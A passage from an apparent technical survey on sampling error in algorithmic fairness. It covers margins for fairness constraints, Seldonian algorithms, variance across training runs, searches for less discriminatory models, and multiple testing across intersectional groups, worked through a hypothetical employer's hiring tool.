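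Cotter and colleagues used a fixed test set for each dataset, so averaging over 100 runs does not remove the sampling error in the test rows. They also did not compare their method with the obvious alternative of training on all the rows with a stricter limit.

### Tightening the limit by a margin

The limit used in training has to be stricter than the one intended for the population, because the most accurate classifier within a limit usually lies right at it. If the limit is 5 points, the measured gap will be about 5 points, and the population gap is as likely to be above 5 as below. Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023), in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, prove that the probability of meeting the limit in the population approaches one half as the sample grows. With more data, the typical violation gets smaller, but violations still happen about half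 the time.

The remedy is to require

sample gap + z × SE ≤ limit

where SE is the standard error of the gap and z is 1.645 for a 95% chance of meeting the limit. Agarwal and colleagues widened the limit to allow for sampling error, whereas Xue and colleagues tighten it so that the classifier they choose is fair in the population.

The table applies this to the employer, assuming it allows a gap of 5 points in either direction. Group A has 2,000 members, both selection rates are near 30%, and the classifier was finished before the employer drew this data. The last column gives Hoeffding's margin for comparison.

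| Members of group B | Margin | Largest measured gap that passes | Chance that a tool with no true gap passes | Hoeffding's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.7 points | None | 0% | 12.5 points |
| 500 | 3.8 points | 1.2 points | 41% | 6.1 points |
| 1,000 | 2.9 points | 2.1 points | 76% | 4.7 points |
| 10,000 | 1.8 points | 3.2 points | 99.5% | 3.0 points |

With 100 members of group B, the margin is wider than the limit, so even a measured gap of zero does not pass. The employer needs about 260 members of group B before any tool can pass, and many more before a fair tool will usually pass.

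Adding the margin during training is harder because the standard error changes with the classifier, which complicates the optimisation. Xue and colleagues get nearly the same effect by requiring the constraint to hold for every slight reweighting of the training rows. The amount of reweighting allowed depends only on z and the number of rows, so the developer does not have to estimate a variance.

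They tested this on the Adult data with a logistic regression and limits of 1 to 5 points on the parity gap between men and women. Over 100 repetitions, the ordinary constraint held on test data about half the time. The calibrated versions, set to hold 60%, 75%, 90% and 95% of the time, held about as often as intended. The 95% version had an error rate about 2 points higher than the ordinary constraint.

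The theory requires a large sample and a model that has a fixed number of parameters with a single best setting. This excludes neural networks with more weights than training examples, which usually have many equally good settings. Each added constraint also raises the chance that at least one fails. If ten independent constraints each hold with 95% probability, all ten hold together only about 60% of the time, so a developer with many groups needs a larger z for each constraint.

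### When the algorithm should return nothing

An algorithm that must always return a classifier cannot promise that it will be fair, because the data may be too few to tell. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, propose "Seldonian" algorithms, which can also answer "No Solution Found". They named them after a fictional character. The user defines the unfair behaviour and a maximum probability of it, such as 5%, and the algorithm works as follows:

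1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses one part to choose a candidate that should perform well and is likely to pass the test in step 3. This means aiming for a gap some way below the limit.
3. It uses the other part to calculate an upper limit on the candidate's gap, with a t-test or Hoeffding's inequality.
4. It returns the candidate if the upper limit is acceptable, and otherwise returns No Solution Found.

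The candidate is complete before the test in step 3, so the margins for a fixed classifier apply, even to a neural network that has memorised the first part of the data. The guarantee is exact with Hoeffding's inequality and approximate with the t-test. It covers only one test, so it no longer holds if developers keep testing new candidates on the same rows.

Thomas and colleagues used the entrance exam scores of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict whether their university grades would average above 3.0. They ran 250 trials with each of five fairness definitions and different amounts of data. Only the Seldonian algorithms reliably kept to the 5% limit on all five definitions, and Thomas and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy. Two other fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each broke the limit on at least one. The two groups were men and women, so the cells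 were large, which favours a method that needs enough data to pass a test.

The 5% is a share of all runs, including those that return nothing. If the algorithm returns a classifier in only 10% of runs, up to half of those classifiers could be unfair. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the work, points out that an algorithm that always returns No Solution Found meets the guarantee. For this reason, *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) also requires that, if a fair and useful classifier exists, the probability of finding one must approach 100% as the amount of data grows.

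That paper gives too few data and conflicting constraints as the two reasons for returning nothing. Collecting data on more people helps only with the first. The table above gives a quick check for too few data, since no candidate can pass if the margin is wider than the limit. Meanwhile, the 2017 paper suggests that the organisation keep using its existing procedure. The guarantee does not cover that procedure, which may have a larger gap than the rejected candidate.

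### Choosing thresholds by rank

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a model that someone else has already trained. *FaiREE* (Li, Zou and Zhang, 2022) handles that case by taking any model that scores people and setting a separate threshold for each group. Its guarantee holds for finite samples and any distribution of scores.

For equal opportunity, the method sorts the scores of the truly positive people in each group and uses one of those scores as that group's threshold. Suppose a group has 100 truly positive people in the sample, and the threshold is the 30th-lowest of their scores. The share of truly positive people in the group's population who score below it then follows a Beta(30, 71) distribution, whatever the distribution of the scores. The group's true positive rate therefore averages about 70%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage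 points. The method can use the two groups' ranks alone to calculate the probability that the gap exceeds the limit. It lists every pair of ranks for which this probability is at most δ and picks the pair with the lowest estimated error.

The list is guaranteed not to be empty only if each group has at least ln(δ/2)/ln(1 − α) truly positive people, where α is the limit on the gap. With δ at 5%, that is 36 people for a limit of 10 points, 72 for 5 points and 368 for 1 point. The employer has about 20 truly positive people in group B, which is too few for any of these limits.

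Those minimums are much too small for a useful tool. With 72 people per group, the pair of thresholds that is sure to qualify has each threshold at the highest score in its cell. The tool then selects about 1 in 73 good candidates in each group, and the gap is small because both rates are close to zero. By the normal approximation, a tool that selects 70% of good candidates needs data on about 650 good candidates per group to meet a 5-point limit on the gap.

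The theorem covers each pair on the list separately. Because the method uses the same rows to pick the most accurate pair, it can favour thresholds that did well in the sample by chance, so a cautious developer would check the result on new rows.

### Training on resampled versions of the data

Splitting the data leaves fewer people for training. Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues (2022) instead train on all the data and require the fairness constraint to hold on many subsets of it (*Improving Fairness Generalization Through a Sample-Robust Optimization Method*).

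They first define the fragility of a fairness result as the smallest share of rows whose removal would push the gap over the limit. Suppose the employer's limit is 10 points. Removing 6 of the 24 people the tool selected in group B leaves 18 of 94, or 19.1%, and widens the gap from 6 points to 10.9. So removing 6 of the 2,100 rows, or 0.3%, is enough to make the tool fail. If B had 10,000 members, 2,400 of them selected, it would take 236 rows out of 12,000, or 2%.

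Building this measure into training is slow, because the algorithm must solve a small optimisation problem each time it considers a new best classifier, and must retrain several times. The practical version draws 10, 30 or 50 random subsets once and enforces the constraint on each of them and on the full training set. Aïvodji and colleagues state that this version has no formal guarantee.

Requiring a classifier to meet the gap limit on every random subset of the sample works much like requiring a margin below the limit on the full sample. If each row has an even chance of being in a subset, the gap in a subset differs from the gap in the full sample by about one standard error. The largest of 30 such differences is about 2.0 standard errors on average, so a classifier that meets the limit on all 30 subsets usually has a full-sample gap about 2.0 standard errors below it. With 10 subsets,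 the figure is 1.5.

Aïvodji and colleagues compared their method with Cotter and colleagues' on networks with 50 hidden units, averaging over 100 runs. These are the test results with the ordinary form of the penalties:

| Dataset | All rows, ordinary constraint | Separate validation rows | 30 random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.5% error, 0.6 points over | 15.7% error, 0.4 points over | 15.6% error, 0.3 points under |
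| COMPAS | 32.8% error, 2.5 points over | 35.2% error, 0.1 points over | 32.6% error, 1.1 points under |
| Bank Marketing | 9.9% error, 0.7 points over | 10.5% error, 0.4 points over | 11.5% error, 0.1 points over |
| Default of Credit Card Clients | 19.3% error, 3.0 points over | 20.4% error, 1.1 points over | 20.2% error, 0.1 points over |

Random subsets gave lower error and smaller violations than separate validation rows on three of the four datasets. On Bank Marketing they also gave a smaller violation, but they raised the error to 11.5%. About 11.7% of the clients accepted the bank's offer, so a network that predicted "no" for everyone would have an error of about 11.7% and no gap. The trained network probably predicted "no" for almost everyone.

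The result depends on how the algorithm applies the penalties. Aïvodji and colleagues used a smooth stand-in for the constraint while fitting the network, as Cotter and colleagues' Algorithm 3 does. With 30 subsets, the violations were 1.5 points on COMPAS and 3.5 on the credit card data. With separate validation rows, they were 0.5 and 1.2, but error was higher.

Resampling also cannot fix memorisation, because a network that fits every training label has no gap in true positive rates on any subset of the training data. The gap does appear on validation data.

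### Which remedy has the best support

Fitting a model on some rows and using other rows to control its gap has the strongest theoretical support, because the fairness guarantee holds for any model. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, apply this design to models that predict a number, such as a salary. They require each group to have the same share of predictions below a few chosen values, rather than the same distribution overall.

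One method fits a model on labelled people, then corrects it using a separate sample of N people. The second sample doesn't need true outcomes, because parity depends only on predictions and groups. The average violation is at most a constant times (1/√N + K²/N), where K is the number of different values a prediction can take. This bound doesn't depend on the quality of the original model, but the corrected model's accuracy does. With K = 100, the second term is 10,000/N, so the correction needs far more than 10,000 people. That may be feasible for parity constraints, because an organisation often has many more applications than known outcomes.

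The experimental support is weaker. Of the experiments described here, only Aïvodji and colleagues' compares two of the remedies directly. Validation rows gave smaller violations with one form of penalty, and random subsets did so with the other. Aïvodji and colleagues also reran Cotter and colleagues' method and confirmed that it reduces violations on Adult and COMPAS and lowers accuracy on COMPAS. They replaced the other two datasets in the original experiments, one because it was private and one because they could not reproduce the published results.

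The choice also depends on whether the organisation may use people's groups when it makes decisions. Woodworth and colleagues' correction, group thresholds and Charpentier and colleagues' method all use groups this way, so they can treat two people with the same score differently. Aïvodji and colleagues kept protected attributes out of their rule-based models to avoid this disparate treatment. An organisation that may not use groups in its decisions can use validation penalties, margins or random subsets during training, followed by a Seldonian test on rows not used in training.

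None of these methods can give the employer a useful guarantee on the gap in true positive rates with only 20 good candidates in group B. If the gap must stay within 5 points, the methods should return "No Solution Found" until the employer has data on several hundred such candidates.

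## Retraining, and choosing among models by their measured gaps

Training usually involves random choices, such as which rows to use and what weights a network starts from, so two runs of the same procedure can produce models with similar accuracy but different gaps. A developer may train many models and keep the one with the smallest measured gap. Chance in the test data then affects both which model the developer chooses and how large its gap appears to be.

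### One model's gap and a method's average gap

The gap that a developer measures after one training run has three parts:

measured gap = the method's average population gap + this model's departure from that average + sampling error

An employer deciding whether to use a tool it has already trained needs to know that tool's own population gap, which is the sum of the first two parts. More test rows make the estimate of this gap more accurate, but retraining doesn't, because it produces a different tool. An employer that will retrain next year, or a researcher comparing two training methods, needs to know the method's average gap and how far individual models' gaps typically are from that average. They cannot estimate these from one model, however many test rows they have.

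If the developer draws new training and test rows for every run, the variance of the measured gaps is the variance of the models' true gaps plus the sampling variance. Suppose ten runs give measured gaps with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, and each measured gap has the employer's standard error of 4.4 points. The standard deviation of the models' true gaps is then about √(5.3² − 4.4²), or 3 points, though ten runs give only a rough estimate. Lum and colleagues use the same subtraction for differences between groups.

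Researchers rarely have new rows for every run, so they usually split one dataset at random many times, training on one part and testing on the other. The test sets therefore overlap. If a third of the rows are held out each time, the variance of a fixed classifier's measured gap across splits is only two thirds of what the standard-error formula gives. As splits are added, the average gap approaches a value that depends on the dataset, so it has sampling error that more splits do not reduce.

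### Variation across splits

In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, an early benchmark, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) ran fairness methods and ordinary classifiers on ten random splits of each of five datasets, training on two thirds of the rows. They were surprised by how much the fairness measures varied from split to split, and believed nobody had reported this before. On the Adult data, for example, one method offered perhaps the best balance of accuracy and equal selection rates for men and women, but its ratio of selection rates had a large standard deviation. They recommended reporting results over a moderate number of random splits.

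Each split changed both the training rows and the test rows, so these standard deviations combine differences between models with sampling error, in proportions that vary by dataset. The smallest dataset, from a dispute over firefighter promotions, has 118 people, which leaves about 39 for testing. If the two groups were equal in size and had selection rates near one half, changing the test rows alone would give the gap a standard deviation of about 13 points. Adult leaves about 10,000 people for testing, so sampling error is less likely to explain large variation there.

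Jourdan, Pons and colleagues (2023), in *Is a Fairness Metric Score Enough to Assess Discrimination Biases*, used language models to predict which of 28 occupations a person has from an online biography. They drew 50 random samples at each of four sizes, from 10,000 to 120,000 biographies, trained a model on 70% of each sample, and measured gender gaps on the remaining 30%. The smaller the sample, the more the gaps varied. For surgeons, 15% of whom are women in these data, most models had a lower true positive rate for women, but some models trained on small samples had a higher one.

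Small group sizes explain much of this. With samples of 10,000, the test set contained 41 people whom the model predicted to be surgeons, compared with 903 at 120,000. Predictive parity compares how often the prediction "surgeon" is right for each gender, so if 15% of the 41 were women, the women's rate was calculated from about 6 people. Gaps in selection rates were much more stable. Jourdan and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of people used to calculate each selection rate. Another reason is that the model predicts "surgeon" for only about 1.4% of people, and rates that close to zero vary little in absolute terms.

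The test sets grew in proportion to the training sets, so the experiment cannot show how much of the extra stability came from better-trained models. The average gap over the 50 samples also changed with sample size, which suggests that the models played a part, because averaging removes most of the sampling error in a signed gap. A company that tests a method on 10,000 records may therefore get a misleading estimate of the gap for the same method trained on 120,000, even if it repeats the test many times.

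### Identical training runs

In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) trained 27 image classifiers 16 times each and measured seven kinds of gap. They used methods for reducing bias on 22 of the classifiers. They kept the data split fixed, along with the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, so every run had the same starting weights and the same order of data. The runs still produced different models because parallel processing and rounding in deep learning software are not perfectly repeatable.

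The demographic parity gap varied most for a model trained on photographs of celebrities, from 27.3 points in one run to 39.9 in another. People usually quote this range of 12.6 points, but the standard deviation was 2.9 points, and the highest and lowest of 16 normally distributed values are on average 3.5 standard deviations apart. The gaps of other models barely varied. For example, the parity gap of a standard network that labelled objects in photographs had a range of less than 0.1 points.

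Small differences matter when a gap is close to a limit or a researcher is comparing two methods. Normalized disparate impact is zero when selection rates are equal, and a US legal case has used 20% as a limit. One network had a value of 17.9% in one run and 20.4% in another. In 14 of 154 comparisons, a method that was less fair than the baseline on average had at least one run that looked fairer. For instance, one method reduced a measure called bias amplification from 7.8% to 6.1% in a single pair of runs, but over 16 runs it averaged 8.7%, compared with 7.4% for the baseline. Qian and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on fairness in deep learning and found that only 11 used repeated training runs.

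Changing the seed adds further variation. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reviews several studies of language models. In one, changing only the seed caused large changes in fairness, while model size had no obvious effect. In another, researchers trained BERT from scratch 25 times with different seeds, and the results led them to question the value of common bias-reduction methods. In a third, such methods gave no statistically significant improvement on clinical texts once the researchers accounted for randomness in training.

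In these experiments every model is tested on the same rows, but two models with equal population gaps can still have different gaps on a finite test set. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, nearly eliminated this problem by treating a whole public dataset as the population. They drew 3,000 people, trained 5,000 models on random parts of that sample, and measured each model's gap on the full dataset. They repeated this 45 times for each of nine combinations of dataset and model type. The highest and lowest gaps in selection rates often differed by about 20 points, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. The range across so many models is larger than the typical difference between two of them. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, a 20-point range implies a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points, similar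 to the largest that Qian and colleagues found for a parity gap.

Hays and colleagues expect less variation with larger training sets, but differences between developers can add variation. *Beyond Static Bias* (2025) examined models from the public leaderboard for CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays, and found that their fairness gaps fluctuated unpredictably, although the bias in the dataset was small and very stable.

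### Repeated cross-validation on German Credit

When data are scarce, researchers often use 10-fold cross-validation. They divide the rows into ten parts, train ten models on nine parts each, and test each model on the part it did not see. In *Uncertainty Matters*, Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2024) did this 10,000 times on the 1,000 people in the German Credit data, with a different random division each time. Equal opportunity gaps between age groups varied more than accuracy did, and two researchers who each ran one cross-validation could disagree about which of two methods was better.

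They propose a Bayesian method that estimates from a single cross-validation how likely each conclusion is. It works as follows:

1. For each group, count the true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. These four counts are the group's confusion matrix.
2. Add 1 to each count and use the totals as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes the plausible values of the four underlying probabilities.
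3. Draw a set of probabilities from that distribution, then draw a new confusion matrix using those probabilities.
4. Calculate accuracy, the fairness gap and any other measure from the new matrices.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and count how often one method beats the other by more than a chosen margin.

Adding 1 to each count pulls extreme rates towards one half. If a model finds 4 of 5 truly positive people in a group, the distribution of the true positive rate is centred near 71% instead of 80%. The effect is negligible when the counts are large.

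The ten test results are not independent, because any two of the models share eight ninths of their training rows. Barrainkua and colleagues therefore divide the combined counts by 1 + 9ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results. Under the usual assumption that ρ is one tenth, the 1,000 people count as about 526. But ρ depends on how sensitive a method is to its training rows, so Barrainkua and colleagues estimate it separately for each method and group. For logistic regression with Hardt and colleagues' correction, the usual assumption gave a 95% region that contained 90% of the 10,000 cross-validation results. The separate estimate roughly doubled the region's area, and the larger region contained 99%.

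One method was practically better than another in 83% of the 10,000 cross-validations and worse in only 2%. For the hardest test, Barrainkua and colleagues picked a division of the data from that 2%, where ordinary cross-validation would have led to the wrong choice. With the usual value of ρ, the Bayesian method gave a 36% probability that the worse method was better and a 32% probability that the better one was. With their own estimate of ρ, the probabilities were 10% and 56%.

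Their "ground truth" is the set of results from dividing the same 1,000 people in different ways. It shows whether another researcher with these data would reach the same conclusion. The population gap may still differ, because if these 1,000 people happen to include unusually creditworthy young applicants, all 10,000 cross-validations share that error.

### The smallest of twenty measured gaps

Suppose a developer trains 20 models, each with a population gap of 10 points, and measures each gap with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 3 points. The smallest of 20 normally distributed values is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so a developer who chooses the model with the smallest measured gap would report, on average, a gap of about 10 − 1.87 × 3 = 4.4 points instead of 10. The expected figure falls to 2.5 points with 100 models and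 0.3 with 1,000.

In practice the models' true gaps differ, so choosing the model with the smallest measured gap finds a better one on average, though its true gap tends to be larger than its measured gap. The table varies how much the true gaps differ, keeping the average gap of 10 points and the 3-point errors.

| Standard deviation of the true gaps | Smallest measured gap among 20 | Average true gap of the chosen model |
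|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4.4 points | 10.0 points |
| 2 points | 3.3 points | 7.9 points |
| 4 points | 0.7 points | 4.0 points |

Searching among models is worthwhile when the differences between them are large compared with the error in measuring them. When a test cell is small, most of the apparent improvement is due to chance.

Errors on a shared test set are correlated, which weakens the effect. If the test set contains unusually strong applicants from group B, every model will select more of them, and this shared error does not change which model has the smallest gap. Only people on whom the models disagree can change the ranking. If two models each select 24% of group B but disagree about 10% of its members, the difference between their measured rates has a standard error of √(0.10/100), or 3.2 points, for the employer's 100 people. It would be 6.0 points if the errors were independent,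 so their correlation is about 0.73. With that correlation, the smallest of the 20 measured gaps is expected to be about 7.1 points instead of 4.4. The reported gap still includes the shared error, so it can be wrong for the same reasons as the gap of any single model.

A bound that covers all 20 models protects against this selection effect. The employer's margin was 13.9 points for one tool fixed in advance. A union bound over 20 models widens it only to 18.7 points, as long as the developer fixed the list of models before seeing the test results. Twenty training runs with different seeds meet this condition because the test rows are not used in training.

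### Using the test results to design the next model

The 18.7-point margin does not hold when a developer looks at each test result before deciding what to try next. Suppose the developer makes 20 small changes to a tool, testing each one and keeping it only if the measured gap shrinks. Each change can be kept or dropped, so the procedure could test any of about 2²⁰, or a million, tools. The union bound has to cover all of them, which widens the margin to 30.4 points even though the developer ran only 20 tests.

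The extra margin guards against lucky errors, which accumulate when a developer adopts several changes because they seem to help. Suppose none of the 20 changes affects the gap, the measured effect of each is noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the effects add up. A developer who adopts only the best-looking change would see a false improvement of about 1.9 points on average. One who adopts every change that seems to help would see a false improvement of about 8 points.

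If the employer tests the finished tool once on a fresh final test set, the margin for a single fixed classifier applies again, but it is wider because the test has fewer rows. If the employer reserves half of its 2,100 applicants for the final test, the test has about 50 members of group B and a margin of 19.7 points. That is much narrower than the 30.4 points for adaptive changes, but slightly wider than the 18.7 points for 20 fixed models tested on all the rows, so a separate final set would not narrow the bound in that case.

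The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork, Hardt and others proposed in 2015, lets developers use the same test rows many times. Developers never see these rows and get each result through a program, which compares the figure from the training rows with the figure from the holdout. If the two are close, the program returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added. After a fixed number of differences above the threshold, it stops returning results. The method suits large test sets better than small groups. One member of the employer's group B moves the gap by a whole point, so noise large enough to hide any one person would have to be several points wide.

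### The search for less discriminatory algorithms

Choosing among models by their gaps matters legally in the United States. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employment, housing or lending practice can be illegal if it disadvantages a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. Usually the plaintiff first shows the disparity, the defendant then shows a business justification, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that an alternative would serve the same purpose with less disparity.

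Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that firms should have to search for less discriminatory models before they deploy one. They reason that many equally accurate models almost always exist, so one with a smaller gap probably does too, and that the firm building the models is far better placed to find it than a rejected applicant. They cite *Robinson v. Lorillard*, in which a federal appeals court held that a practice was necessary only if no acceptable alternative had less racial impact, and federal guidelines from 1978, under which employers are expected to make a reasonable search for alternatives when they validate a hiring test. They also cite the independent monitor of the lender Upstart, who found models with less disparate impact and comparable performance after a fairly limited search.

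One test counts two models as equivalent if their accuracies on a test set are within some threshold of each other. This test cannot by itself show that a smaller fairness gap will persist on new data. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) gives an example of how a definition based on measured performance can fail. Suppose a court measures accuracy on the firm's development data and disparity on the people who applied later. If no two applicants are identical, a plaintiff can propose a rule that selects exactly the truly positive people in the development data and everyone in the later data. The rule has perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no disparity on the second, but it is useless for future applicants.

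Laufer and colleagues argue that no sharp line separates that rule, which nobody would accept, from an ordinary model that has overfitted. By the time of a trial, both sides may have seen all the data, so no held-out sample remains to expose the overfitting. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller disparity. If two models come from the same class, such as decision trees of the same depth, the court can compare their measured results on representative data. If a plaintiff proposes a complex neural network to replace a simple model, the court has to consider how likely the network is to have overfitted.

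The definition doesn't specify which data to use. Suppose a firm has two models that look the same in development and picks one arbitrarily. After a year of applications, the other turns out to have the smaller gap. A plaintiff can then use the new data to present that model as the alternative the firm should have chosen. Laufer and colleagues suggest judging the firm's past conduct on the development data alone, and using all the data to decide which model it should use from now on. They acknowledge that courts would have to weigh these aims against each other.

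They also tested how well a simple search works. For each combination of dataset, model type and search method, they trained 10,000 models, either on resampled training rows or with new random seeds. They drew up to 100 of these models at a time, picked the one with the smallest gap on an evaluation set, and measured it on a separate test set. They repeated this 2,000 times. The results for 100 models are:

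| Dataset and model | Change in gap on the test set | How often the chosen model also had the smallest test gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | −4.5 points | 73% |
| Adult, logistic regression | −1.7 points | 64% |
| Adult, random forest (resampled rows) | −1.0 points | 37% |
| Adult, random forest (new seeds) | −0.6 points | 30% |
| German Credit, all four searches | −1.4 to +0.2 points | 0.4% to 1.8% |

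The change is relative to the average of the models in the search. On Adult, all four searches reduced the gap, and for the random forests the chosen model was also slightly better on Laufer and colleagues' measure of usefulness. On German Credit, none of the changes was statistically significant. Measuring the gaps on the evaluation set was hardly better at finding the model with the smallest test gap than picking one of the 100 models at random, which would succeed 1% of the time. The starting gap on German Credit was also very small, leaving little to improve.

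The 2,000 repetitions drew different models but used the same evaluation and test sets. The reported significance therefore accounts for variation in which models the search included, but not for sampling error in the test set. This omission matters little for a large dataset such as Adult.

The last column shows that even a successful search often rejects the model that turns out to have the smallest gap on new data. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against some scholars' suggestion to penalise firms that considered and rejected a less discriminatory model.

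### When a firm can stop searching

A firm that keeps retraining might always find a slightly better model, so a duty to search needs a stopping point. US regulators have given inconsistent guidance on how much cost a firm must accept for an alternative. Hays and colleagues (December 2025, revised May 2026) treat the search as a decision about whether to train one more model. The firm chooses a threshold γ, the cost of training a model divided by the value it places on reducing the gap by one unit. It should continue while the expected reduction in the gap from the next model exceeds γ.

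The expected reduction is the probability that the next model beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The firm knows neither, so the rule uses upper limits for both. The improvement cannot be larger than the best gap so far, because the smallest possible gap in their setup is zero. For the probability, Hays and colleagues prove that after t models (t at least 2), the chance that the next one is better is at most

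1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

This limit holds at every t at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the firm can check it after each model and stop at any point. On average, the chance that model t + 1 is the best so far is only 1/(t + 1), but it could be much higher for a firm that has been unlucky. At 95% confidence, the limit is 27% after 20 models, 7% after 100 and 1% after 1,000.

Suppose the smallest measured gap is 5 points and the firm would not train another model for an expected reduction of less than 0.1 points. It can stop when 5 times the limit falls below 0.1, which takes about 450 models. If the firm assumes that better models are at least as rare as slightly worse ones, the expected reduction is at most 2.5 times the limit, and about 205 models are enough.

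The guarantee extends to true gaps under one more assumption. The firm sees only measured gaps, and the smallest of them tends to understate that model's true gap. Hays and colleagues assume that this error does not shrink as the search goes on, so any further fall in the measured gap is at least as large as the fall in the true gap. (The inequality printed for this assumption is reversed, which seems to be a slip, because the proof needs the version in words.) The firm can then be 95% confident that the next model's expected reduction in the true gap is no more than γ.

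They tested the rule on income data from Adult, employment data from Alabama and mortgage data from New York, using their simulated populations so the right stopping point was known. After about 60 models, the real gain from training another was hundredths of a percentage point, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than 10. Following the rule usually meant training tens of models more than necessary, and it overshot further with logistic regression and on the mortgage data. A second version, which estimates the likely improvement from the search itself, did no better because it had to allow for the uncertainty in that estimate.

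Hays and colleagues estimate that each model cost them about $0.00004 to train, so the overshoot was cheap. Commercial lenders may have hundreds of thousands or millions of records, which makes each model more expensive to train and probably makes the models more alike. The guarantee also covers only repeated runs of one fixed random procedure, so it does not carry over when a firm changes its features after seeing the results or collects better data.

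The rule also depends on the test rows the firm has. If a model happens to have a measured gap of zero on the employer's 2,100 applicants, retraining stops at once, because no later model could have a smaller gap on those rows. That model's population gap could still be 6 points, and testing the candidate models on more members of group B might reveal a better one.

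## Many groups and groups with few members

An audit of single attributes can miss a disparity that appears only when they are combined. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a population split evenly between Black and white people and, independently, between men and women. A classifier that selects only Black men and white women, and selects all of them, selects half of each race and half of each sex. Both gaps are zero, although it rejects all Black women and all white men. An auditor has to examine combinations to find this disparity, but each added attribute divides the same sample among more groups, and each extra group adds another chance of a false alarm.

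### Forty groups and forty tests

Five racial categories, four age bands and two sexes make 40 groups. If the employer's 2,100 applicants were spread evenly over them, each group would have about 52 people. Real group sizes are much less even. When Ferrara and colleagues divided the Adult census data this way, one group in their test data was empty and another had two people.

Suppose a tool treats all 40 groups equally and an auditor tests each group at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%, so the auditor has an 87% chance of at least one. The average number of false alarms is two, whether or not the tests are independent. If the auditor also tests each attribute alone and each pair of attributes, the number of groups rises to 89 and the average number of false alarms to between four and five.

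The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 40 groups, the auditor reports a disparity only if its p-value is below 0.125%. By the union bound, the chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, even if the tests depend on each other. However, a gap must be 3.23 standard errors wide to be reported, instead of 1.96. The table shows the chance of detecting a real disparity if all 40 groups are the same size and the tool selects 20% of one group and 30% of everyone else.

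| People in each group | Chance of detection, no correction | Chance of detection, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 43% | 7% |
| 100 | 69% | 22% |
| 200 | 94% | 60% |
| 500 | over 99% | 99% |

For an 80% chance of detection, the correction roughly doubles the number of people needed. That number then rises slowly as more groups are tested, reaching about three times the number for a single test at 1,000 groups.

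Two other standard corrections are less strict than Bonferroni. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never flags fewer groups. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, the average share of false alarms among the flagged groups. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/40 and flags the k groups with the smallest p-values. If ten groups show strong disparities, the tenth smallest p-value only has to be at most 0.0125. Its guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way. This method suits a first screening, after which the auditor collects new data on the flagged groups.

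An auditor with a specific concern can also divide the 5% unequally, as long as they choose the split before seeing the results. If complaints have come mainly from Black women, the auditor could give the test for that group 2.5% and share the rest among the other 39 tests.

### Guarantees for a whole family of groups

Some families of groups are too large to list. Kearns and colleagues consider, for example, every group that a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes can pick out. Uniform convergence, which earlier covered every classifier in a family, can cover every group in a family too. Their condition for equal selection rates is

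(group's share of the population) × |group's selection rate − overall selection rate| ≤ γ

for every group in the family. For false positive rates, the share counts only the group's truly negative members.

With m rows, the sample and population values of the left-hand side differ, for all classifiers and groups at once, by an amount of order

√( ((d_H + d_G) × ln m + ln(1/δ)) / m )

Here d_H and d_G are the VC dimensions of the family of classifiers and the family of groups. A family's VC dimension is the largest number of people it can divide in every possible way, which is 19 for weighted sums of 18 attributes. If the developer fixed the classifier in advance, only d_G matters of the two.

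No guarantee of this kind can cover every possible group. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. An auditor who could define groups after seeing the errors would always find a violation.

The group's size does not appear in the error because the weighted deviation is an average over all m rows, in which people outside the group count as zero. For the employer's 2,100 applicants and 40 groups, Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound gives a margin of 4.2 points on every weighted deviation, treating the overall rate as known. With a million groups, the margin is 6.5 points.

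These margins are nearly useless for a small group, though. To get a margin for group B's actual deviation, the employer has to divide by B's share of the sample, 4.8%, which turns 4.2 points into 88. Bounding B's rate directly from its own 100 members, with the same allowance for 40 groups, gives a margin of 19 points.

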